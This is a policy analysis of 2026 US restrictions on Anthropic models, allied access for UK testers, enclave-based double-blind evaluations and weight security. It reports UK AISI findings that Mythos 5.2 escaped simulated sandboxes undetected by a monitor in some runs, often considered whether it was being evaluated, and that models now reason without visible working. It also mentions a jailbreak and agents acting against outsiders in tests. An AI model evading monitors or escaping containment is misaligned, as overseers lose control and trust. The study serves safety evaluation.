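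These results are strong evidence against the claim that the flaw had released a new weapon. Blocking Fable would not keep an ability from China if a Chinese model already had it. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also says the abilities in Amazon's report were not new. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some officials involved later considered the document misleading.

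The government's wider concern, that a worse jailbreak would follow, was more reasonable. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities. But officials acted on the jailbreak Amazon had reported, and the evidence that it was dangerous was poor.

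Anthropic also objected to the procedure. In its first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for that power days earlier.

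At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, defended the decision, saying the government had based it on its own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He acknowledged that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter but said the rules did not require them to. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. None of this proves that officials were punishing Anthropic, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

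### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. Their foreign employees could use it too, as could Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). 9to5Mac reports that more than 100 US institutions were cleared to receive it. A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at an approved American company but not at a bank in Paris. Fable 5 remained restricted.

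On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). OpenAI had received no export order, but it limited the release at the government's request and called this a short-term step. The two companies were therefore in much the same position, although only Anthropic was under a legal restriction.

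Commerce lifted the export controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also refused more harmless programming requests. The company says researchers from CAISI, the American testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

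The company also made commitments to the US government about later models:

- It would give American agencies earlier access to the most advanced models and their safeguards, with its own technical staff working alongside the testers.
- It would promptly tell them about serious jailbreaks and show them its reports on misuse before publication.
- It would provide computing power and dedicated staff for joint research.
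- It would work with them and other companies on a voluntary security and testing standard.

Anthropic presented these commitments as an extension of its existing cooperation, but Lutnick's letter of 26 June had mentioned a commitment on future releases, so they were at least part of the settlement. Anthropic made no similar promises to allied governments, and said only that the arrangement might eventually offer a model for global coordination.

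Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly than access to Fable 5. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence, but it said it was still coordinating with the government before extending access to more American and international partners. UK AISI had the model by late July, when it ran the hacking tests that affected outsiders.

### Allied reactions and the G7

European politicians saw the June order as proof that Europe depended too heavily on American technology. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, collected their reactions. The French MP Philippe Latombe called the order a "kill switch". Bruno Retailleau, a conservative leader, warned that a country that relies on others for technology can be unplugged overnight. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said Europe needed more technological sovereignty and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Anthropic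 had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days.

Christakis does not think the United States was targeting Europe. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, and American users lost it too. He argues that the government had no ready legal way to stop Americans from using an American model at home. The emergency powers it uses for sanctions require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, not recalling a product. On this view, the order singled out foreigners because export law, which applies to foreigners, was the quickest tool available.

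This explains the letter of 12 June well, but it explains the partial release two weeks later less well. By then the government could choose who got Mythos 5 back, and it began with American organisations. It may have wanted to protect American infrastructure first, without meaning to harm Europe. Even so, American hospitals and power companies could start looking for flaws in their systems sooner than British hospitals or German power companies could.

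Christakis criticises the order because it stopped a French or British specialist who was protecting a power grid but did not apply to an American criminal, and because the United States gave its allies no notice. He still rejects the conclusion that Europe would be better off without these models, because its hospitals and banks need them to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

Chatham House says that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. Christopher Padilla, who ran US export controls under President George W. Bush, pointed out in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that the same bureau was allowing sales of advanced AI chips to China. He called the administration's approach "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

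Allied leaders had a chance to negotiate better terms at the G7 summit in Evian in June, where President Trump met the heads of the main AI companies. One proposal was a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give certain countries access to the most advanced models. Lutnick's second letter used the same phrase for approved organisations. Chatham House describes attempts at the summit to renegotiate the scheme, and warns that the scheme would increase fears of being left behind among countries outside it.

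According to RUSI, the leaders did not discuss the export order when they met the companies, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. The White House and Anthropic did begin working on a way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. That could make a future American decision less arbitrary, but it would not give an ally any right of access to a model.

### The September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September without first giving it to UK AISI. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. The company said only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others.

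A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the United States had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026) says in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic appeared to have complied. Both companies declined to comment. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to the Anthropic model.

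A senior US official told Politico that the request was made because the developers were American and the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. The official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

Washington could make the request because the companies are American, but their nationality is no reason to think British testing is dangerous. The need to secure American systems is a better argument for the request. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software could expose American networks, and each additional group of testers adds to the risk of a leak. The US government would want to fix the most serious flaws before more people had access to the model.

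However, British testers had worked on earlier models before release without delaying the Americans, and they might find dangers the Americans missed. British government networks also run much of the same software as American ones, so Britain has an equally urgent reason to look for flaws. The claim that the policy was consistent is also hard to assess. UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch in June, which would fit the policy only if the Americans had examined the model first.

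In the remarks Politico published, the official did not mention the July tests in which UK AISI's agents had acted against outsiders. Those tests might have been another reason to restrict access, but a concern about containment would have called for conditions on how the institute ran its tests rather than an American review first.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The interruption lasted longer than the 17 days since Politico revealed the request, because Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without British testing by 9 September.

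Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Britain was preparing to argue for tougher AI security and international regulation by the time the White House reversed its ban. He called the reversal a big win for Britain but expected a fight over Britain's next demands.

### Why UK AISI was exposed to both

The June letter was a legal order, and Anthropic faced penalties if it disobeyed. Letting UK AISI use Fable 5 without a licence would have broken US law. Because the order was in writing, Bloomberg could publish it, lawyers could examine its grounds and a customer could challenge it in court. Commerce also had to issue further letters to relax and then remove the restriction.

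The September request created no known legal duty, so OpenAI and Anthropic could have refused it. But Kessler had told Congress in July that the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if companies did not follow the route set out in the June executive order. Both companies had seen the government use one of those tools a month earlier. RUSI adds that they had a commercial motive to comply, because a company Washington trusts may find it easier to win government contracts. An informal request gives a court much less to review, and this one became public only because someone told a newspaper.

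UK AISI could not counter either measure because it had no legal power to demand a model. Turkey at least had a signed agreement to cite when the United States removed it from the F-35 programme.

A British law requiring companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain would help more if Washington had informally asked developers to withhold models from British testers than if it had ordered them to. A developer that followed an informal request could lose British customers, so it would have a reason to resist or to ask Washington for an exception. But if US law forbade the transfer, Britain could only keep the model off its market, and its testers still wouldn't see it.

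The October reversal did not change this position. American companies could share new models with UK AISI again but did not have to, and the White House could repeat its request before the next release.

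## Ways to test a model without handing it over

UK AISI was easy to cut off in 2026 because its testers mostly reach models through the developers' own computers. A copy of the weights would end that dependence, but few developers would hand one over because they could never be sure of getting it back. Several arrangements fall between these two, and each gives testers more access but makes the model somewhat less secure.

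### What each kind of access shows and leaks

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels. Black-box testers see only what goes in and what comes out, grey-box testers see or adjust some of the model's workings, and white-box testers have the run of them. In practice the choices are finer than that:

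| Access | What testers can learn | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the model, as customers will meet it, gives dangerous help or falls for jailbreaks | Working jailbreaks; answers for distillation; the test questions, to the developer |
| Queries with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got past its filters and refusals | Dangerous instructions, and a powerful tool for anyone who steals a tester's password |
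| Visible reasoning and logs | Why the model failed or refused, and whether it planned something its answer left out | Problem-solving methods that a competitor could train on |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | How much ability an attacker could bring out by retraining | Recipes and training data for stripping out safeguards |
| Internal activations (the numbers inside the model as it works) | Whether the model holds knowledge or shows signs of deception that its answers hide | Design details, and possibly some of the weights |
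| Full weights | All of the above, plus tests the developer never planned for | The finished model |

Small additions to query access can reveal more than they seem to. Some interfaces show log-probabilities, which express the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Log-probabilities make scores more precise, because a tester can see when the model nearly gave the right answer. Charnock and colleagues point out that researchers have also used them to work out details of a commercial model's size and architecture.

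Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate the risks of each kind of access after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous. They rate plain queries among the safest, but still see a medium risk of model theft through distillation and a high risk of jailbreaks. The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and Google supported the project. The framework covers private evaluators rather than governments, but its warnings about ordinary carelessness apply to governments too. For example, a tester's account may stay open after the test ends, and a thief could then use it.

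The study also describes Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. Someone put the full weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and Meta could not get them back.

Testers need time and background information as well as access. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. A team with five days of access to a model's activations may not have time to build a tool to read them. Developers can also help without revealing much. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that their findings did not contradict each other, without showing METR the company's results.

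### Why answers alone may miss a problem

A query test assumes that a model's answers are a fair guide to what it can and will do. UK AISI reported on 2 December 2026 that this assumption is getting harder to make. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked how easily a monitor could catch a model doing something undesirable, and found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

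凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Testers who read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing will learn less from a model that can solve such problems without writing anything down.

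The institute also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer environments, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

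Models often suspect that they are being tested, and this is the most important finding for query tests. In 96 per cent of runs in a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Neither result proves that the models behaved better because they suspected a test, but a tester who sees only good answers can't rule that out.

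With deeper access, testers can also look for patterns in the activations that accompany lying, or briefly retrain the model to see whether it already had an ability it did not show. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning had missed entirely. These methods are imperfect too, and someone still has to interpret the patterns. But they don't depend on the model's answers about itself, which is a good reason for allied institutes to ask for more than query access.

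### The developer's servers and the secure room

The simplest way to give deeper access is to keep the model on the developer's servers and build a better interface. Testers can then send in training data or request activations without receiving the weights. The developer can see everything the testers do, which helps it protect the model but prevents them from keeping their work secret. It may promise not to record their questions, but they can't check whether it keeps that promise. They also can't easily confirm that the version on the server is the one the developer will release.

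Another option is a secure room, where testers work on computers with no outside connection. Staff vet the visitors, escort them and check what they take away. Charnock and colleagues note that such rooms are routine in other industries. They suit small teams who need to read sensitive documents or study a model's internals, though the developer must provide staff to run them. Testers can bring their questions on their own machine and wipe it afterwards, but they will still remember what they saw. If the room is in California and the visitors are British, showing them controlled technology could also count as a deemed export.

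In both arrangements, one side owns the machine and the other has to trust the owner. Confidential computing is meant to remove the need for that trust.

### How confidential computing works

A computer normally decrypts data before working on it, so whoever runs the machine can read the data then. Confidential computing keeps the data encrypted in memory even while a program is using it. The protected part of the machine is called an enclave. The processor creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops.

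Encryption alone would not help if the program inside the enclave were designed to copy out the secrets, so users also need to check which program is running. This check is called attestation, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains it in detail. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. As the enclave starts, the machine calculates a fingerprint (a "hash") of each layer of software before running it. Changing even one character of the software would change the fingerprint. The chip signs the list of fingerprints, and anyone can use the manufacturer's published certificate to check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

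A fingerprint means little unless users know which software it belongs to, so the source code is public. Anyone who builds the program from it should get an identical copy with the same fingerprint. A country that doesn't trust its partner's engineers can have its own engineers build the program and compare the fingerprints.

### A test with two secrets

*Double Blind Evals* applies this to what *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls a mutual privacy problem. Suppose country A has a model whose weights it won't show to anyone, and country B has 100 secret questions about attacking power networks. Both countries want to learn only how many of the questions the model can answer. The steps below mostly follow Trask and colleagues, but the signed record of the result comes from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

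1. The countries agree on the version of the model, the number of questions, the marking method and the result they will receive, which is one score rounded to a whole percentage. A gives B a fingerprint of the weights.
2. B rents a suitable machine from a cloud company and starts the agreed software in an enclave. Renting it gives B no special power except to turn it off.
3. Each country sends the enclave a new random number and asks for a signed report. The report must include that number, which shows that it isn't an old one. Each country checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those its own engineers calculated.
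4. A supplies a mock model and B supplies some invented questions, so that their engineers can get the two sets of code working together.
5. Each country submits its real code for the other to read. It may black out secret passages, but a checking tool confirms that these use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Nothing runs until both countries approve.
6. A encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can open them, and B does the same with its questions. The enclave checks that the weights match the fingerprint from step 1.
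7. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and B's program marks the answers.
8. Both countries receive the score, say 62 per cent, in a signed record that ties it to the fingerprints of the model and the test. The enclave then shuts down and its keys disappear.

The result is a little more informative than the red or green light on the British-Norwegian warhead detector, but the principle is the same. Unlike that detector, an enclave relies on modern chips far too complicated for either side to inspect.

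### What each country must still trust

Both countries have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If its secret keys leaked, someone could forge a report from an enclave that did not exist. The software built into the processor is also closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their system's security depends on the manufacturer and the cloud company not working together against a user, and on none of the software having a serious flaw.

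That assumption is easier to accept between two companies than between two governments. If Britain used this method on an American model, the developer, the cloud company and the chipmaker might all be American, and a US government order could in principle require the cooperation that the design assumes is unlikely. In the pilot described below, Google owned both the model and the cloud.

Country B must also trust that A uploaded the model it will release. A could train a weaker copy to fail questions about power networks, have B test that copy and release a different one. The fingerprint reveals the swap only if someone later compares it with the model that customers use. Schnabl and colleagues address this by publishing the signed result and running the released model in an enclave too, where users can check that it is the one that passed. Few commercial services currently offer this check.

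Country A can't see the questions, so it has to take B's word that they are sensible and that the marking is fair. Before delaying a release because of an alarming score, A will want to know which questions the model answered.

Unless the partners have already split control of the key that decrypts A's next model, A can refuse to upload it to the enclave, just as American developers could withhold their models from UK AISI in September.

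### What a score can give away

A score out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂(101), or about 6.7 bits of information. A list showing which questions the model got right can carry up to 100 bits, and the full answers far more. This is why the countries agree on the form of the result before they start. Some leaks are still possible:

- **Subtraction.** If B runs 99 questions and then adds one more, the difference between the two totals shows whether the model could answer the extra question. B has learned an individual result from scores that were supposed to hide it.
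- **A doctored model.** A could upload a model that answers correctly only when a question mentions a particular make of industrial controller. The score would tell A what share of B's questions mention it. With enough such models, A could map the whole test.
- **Hidden digits.** B's marking program could bury information in the decimal places. Fifteen free digits can carry about 50 bits. At that rate B would need more than 600 million runs to copy a small model of 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, but a short secret, such as the threshold at which a filter blocks a request, would fit in one.

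Repeated testing can also make a score misleading. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. Suppose all 27 would average 80 per cent on tests of 100 questions. The standard error of each score would be √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the 27 scores would be about 8 points too high on average. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, which makes the real effect smaller.

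The countries can prevent much of this by fixing the questions in advance, rounding the score, allowing one run per version and retiring questions after a few tests. These limits are awkward for testers, who often need several runs to get a fair result. When the British and American institutes tested o1, they read transcripts and repaired their tools before trusting the scores. In the Network's hacking exercise, 13 to 40 per cent of the agents' failed tasks had run into faults in the test computers, which nobody could have discovered from the scores alone.

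A sensible compromise is to do the repairs in the open, using practice questions, and keep the enclave for the final run. The countries could also agree that if a score is above some threshold, a few named people from each side may read the transcripts. That would weaken the secrecy in the cases where the details matter most, but a government is unlikely to delay a model's release because of one unexplained number.

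Enclaves are also poorly suited to testing agents that use the internet, because the software has to block outgoing messages. The testers would have to put a simulated network inside the enclave with the model. A simulated network would have prevented the harm UK AISI risked in July, but it would also have made the test less realistic.

### The pilots so far

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this kind of work, ran an early trial in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic staff. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small test on Nvidia H100 chips. Instead of its own model, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an openly available OpenAI model from 2019, and the test used five rows of a public biology dataset. The test showed that the parts could work together, but neither the model nor the data was secret.

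Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype at Cambridge in 2025 around Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Their Amazon enclave ran only on ordinary processors, so they compressed the model to fit. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests. It produced fewer than two tokens per second, while the uncompressed model produced 202 on a graphics chip. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the graphics chip. The paper gives a ratio of 21.7, which matches its figure for ordinary processors without an enclave.

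Compression also affected the test results. The model got 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions right when compressed in the enclave and 58.9 per cent when uncompressed on the graphics chip. Testing a compressed model for dangerous abilities could similarly understate what the full model can do.

Newer chips remove most of that overhead. On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, running in an H100 enclave on Google's cloud. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first double-blind test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. AVERI, an American institute that studies AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own private prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore.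 According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

Trask and colleagues, citing work from 2023, put the extra computing required at less than 5 per cent. The Singapore test is the closest yet to the example of countries A and B, since a government body kept its questions from a foreign company and still got a result. But "frontier-class" is a generous description of Flash-Lite, which is one of Google's smaller models and had been on sale since 2025. The largest models need many chips working together, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that confidential computing did not yet support this on the graphics chips they considered. The pilot used a machine with a single H100, so it does not show how well the method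 would work for an unreleased model like Mythos.

Other projects are trying to control what comes out of the enclave. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses Qwen3-8B, a model chosen from a different company than the three it supervises, to monitor and paraphrase text. Rewording an answer could destroy a message hidden in its exact phrasing, but the monitor is itself a language model and can make mistakes. NIST has also arranged to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the data owner's secrets, and plans to draw on the results for voluntary standards.

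Researchers have broken enclaves several times. Schnabl and colleagues list attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing, attacks that interfere with the enclave while it runs, and attacks that make two memory addresses lead to the same data. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. The team extracted secret keys, in some cases including those used for attestation. The attack requires physical access to the machine. An outsider would struggle to get that access at a large data centre, but the owner already has it, so a country that worries about its partner should not let that partner house the computer.

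### How well developers guard the weights

An enclave protects weights during a test, but the developer has to protect its own copies all the time. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels according to the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it is likely to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target |
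| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met SL3. Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025 meant to stop criminal groups, but did not claim that they would stop a state that specifically targeted the company. Developers say little about their defences, partly because the details would help attackers, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which level any developer meets today.

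Belfield expects companies to need help from their governments' intelligence agencies to reach SL4 or SL5. A British government site built for top-secret work might therefore guard a copy of the weights better than the company that made them, although an ally is usually seen as the weak link. Even so, a second copy gives thieves a second target, and stealing either copy would be enough.

Two incidents in October 2026 involved company secrets that were not stored with the model weights. In one, Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's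 Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for reporting flaws, and that Cathedral disputed this.

On 9 October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

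Stolen messages or a recorded meeting can still be very valuable, because they might reveal how a company trains its models, which flaws it has not fixed or when it plans a release. Hurel and colleagues treat such leaks as a separate danger from model theft, because a competitor that learns the methods can build a similar model without stealing the weights. A joint test would create more of this material in every participating country, because staff would email about an unreleased model, meet to discuss its weaknesses and store their notes with outside software suppliers.

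## Which lessons from weapons programmes carry over to AI

The case for applying the experience of weapons programmes to AI is an argument from analogy. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Allies that built weapons together risked leaks, and junior partners risked depending on a senior partner that could act alone.
2. Some arrangements reduced these risks, among them sealed units, joint committees and a jointly owned design authority.
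3. Allies that test or build AI models together face the same two risks.
4. The conditions that let those arrangements work for weapons also hold for AI.
5. Similar arrangements should therefore make joint AI work safer.

Partners in weapons programmes clearly risk having their secrets stolen and becoming dependent on an ally. A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge secrets from a Dutch subcontractor, and Britain still can't upgrade the F-35's software on its own.

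It is harder to show that the remedies worked. Nobody has run the same programme twice, once with sealed units and once without. Some leaks also go unnoticed, so the lack of a known repeat of the Khan case is only modest evidence that Urenco's later rules work. GCAP's partners have not yet had a serious disagreement that would test their equal terms. The record shows more clearly what failed. Past payments did not protect Turkey's place in the F-35 programme or Britain's in Galileo, and Urenco's rule on foreign staff was of little use when the partners couldn't see whether each country applied it.

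In AI, the danger of unilateral control is well documented, because Washington restricted British testers' access twice in 2026. The danger of a leak through an allied government is more of an inference. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked after the company gave them to outside researchers, not to a government institute, but a government tester with the same files could have lost them in the same way.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that conditions are similar. AI differs from weapons in at least five relevant ways, and each affects some arrangements more than others.

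### A stolen model works at once

A thief would need a factory to build a fighter from stolen plans, but needs only chips to run a stolen AI model, and the developer can't supervise how the copy is used. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or hazardous biology tasks that the evaluators set.

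One reply is that chips are AI's equivalent of factories. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Someone who stole a model would face the same limit when trying to serve millions of customers.

Belfield uses a similar point to defend the comparison with nuclear technology. Each good that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Governments could therefore watch the few companies able to train the largest models. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less appealing if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

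His argument applies better to training a model than to using a stolen one. A criminal group that wants help breaking into one hospital needs far fewer chips than Moonshot does. AI partners therefore have less time to respond to a theft than weapons partners do, and should rely more on measures that prevent copying, such as sealed units and enclaves, than on prosecution or arbitration. They would also need to report a loss to each other within hours.

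### Private companies own the models

No ally commissioned Claude or GPT, so a treaty between Washington and London would not by itself oblige Anthropic to share anything.

Weapons makers also have private property to protect. Lockheed Martin kept key rights to the F-35's maintenance data, and Dassault feared losing its design knowledge to Airbus. A government can also control a model without owning it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models or his sources, so outsiders can't check how often it happens.

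If his account is right, American officials already have some of the power over AI models that they have over arms exports, but without published rules. Either the company or the government can then refuse an ally's request. An agreement that copied the GCAP treaty would bind only governments, so it would need a separate commitment from the developer. That commitment would not be enough on its own, because Washington could order the company to break it.

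### Models are replaced in months

Air forces keep fighters for decades, while AI developers replace their best models several times a year. One way to judge how quickly an AI secret loses value is to measure how long it takes open-weight models, which anyone can download, to match closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. Epoch AI, a research group, measures the gap between open and closed models with an index of general ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the institute's own hacking tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some of which have private questions.

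| Source | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
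| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason to be cautious about the shorter estimates. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which makes their models look better than they are. The gap in hacking also seems to be shrinking, since UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

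On these figures, an ability that only closed models have today could be available to anyone in three to ten months. A company's methods may stay valuable for longer, because a competitor can match a model's score without learning how its developer trained it, and because methods carry over from one model to the next.

Delays matter more for systems with short lifetimes. The State Department took an average of 16.6 days to process the AUKUS licence requests it studied. That is negligible over the life of a fighter aircraft but about 18 per cent of Raschka's 93 days. If allies had to apply again for every model, they could spend much of its useful life waiting for approval.

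Weapons agreements don't have to be this slow, though. The 1958 agreement between Britain and the United States has lasted through several generations of warheads because it covers a relationship rather than a single design. An AI agreement could likewise cover every model above some level of ability, since a list of named models would soon be out of date. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on one independent index than Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The model's developer had promised to publish the weights within two weeks, after which allied institutes could test it without permission.

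### A developer can withdraw a hosted model in minutes

An air force keeps the jets it has bought during a dispute with the supplier, but foreign users of an AI model can lose access almost immediately. In June 2026, the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users.

Being able to withdraw access quickly also makes sharing safer. A developer can close an account if someone steals the tester's password, whereas Meta could not get LLaMA back after its weights leaked. Some developers would probably refuse to share an unreleased model if they couldn't end access quickly. Hosting therefore reduces the risk of a leak, but it also makes it more likely that one party will control access alone.

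The notice periods in weapons treaties don't fit this problem well. A country must give 12 months' notice before leaving GCAP, almost four times Raschka's 93 days. Testers need a year's notice less than they need a guarantee that access will last until they finish the test, with an exception for a security breach. The US government would have to give that guarantee too.

### The result of a test can be dangerous

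Weapons partners also keep test results secret. But a flaw in a fighter mainly endangers the people who fly it or depend on it for protection. If an AI model finds a flaw in a common encryption method, everyone who uses that method is at risk, including countries that had no part in the test.

AI companies first faced an easy version of this problem. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details without putting anyone at immediate risk.

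Later discoveries did affect systems in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them and did not publish their methods. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

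Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering whether to require American security clearances for sensitive work and that it see important findings first. The story relies on two anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish whether these requirements would be formal rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

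There is a good case for keeping the details secret for a while, because replacing encryption takes time. Even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish replacing theirs until the first half of 2027. Announcing a fix can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

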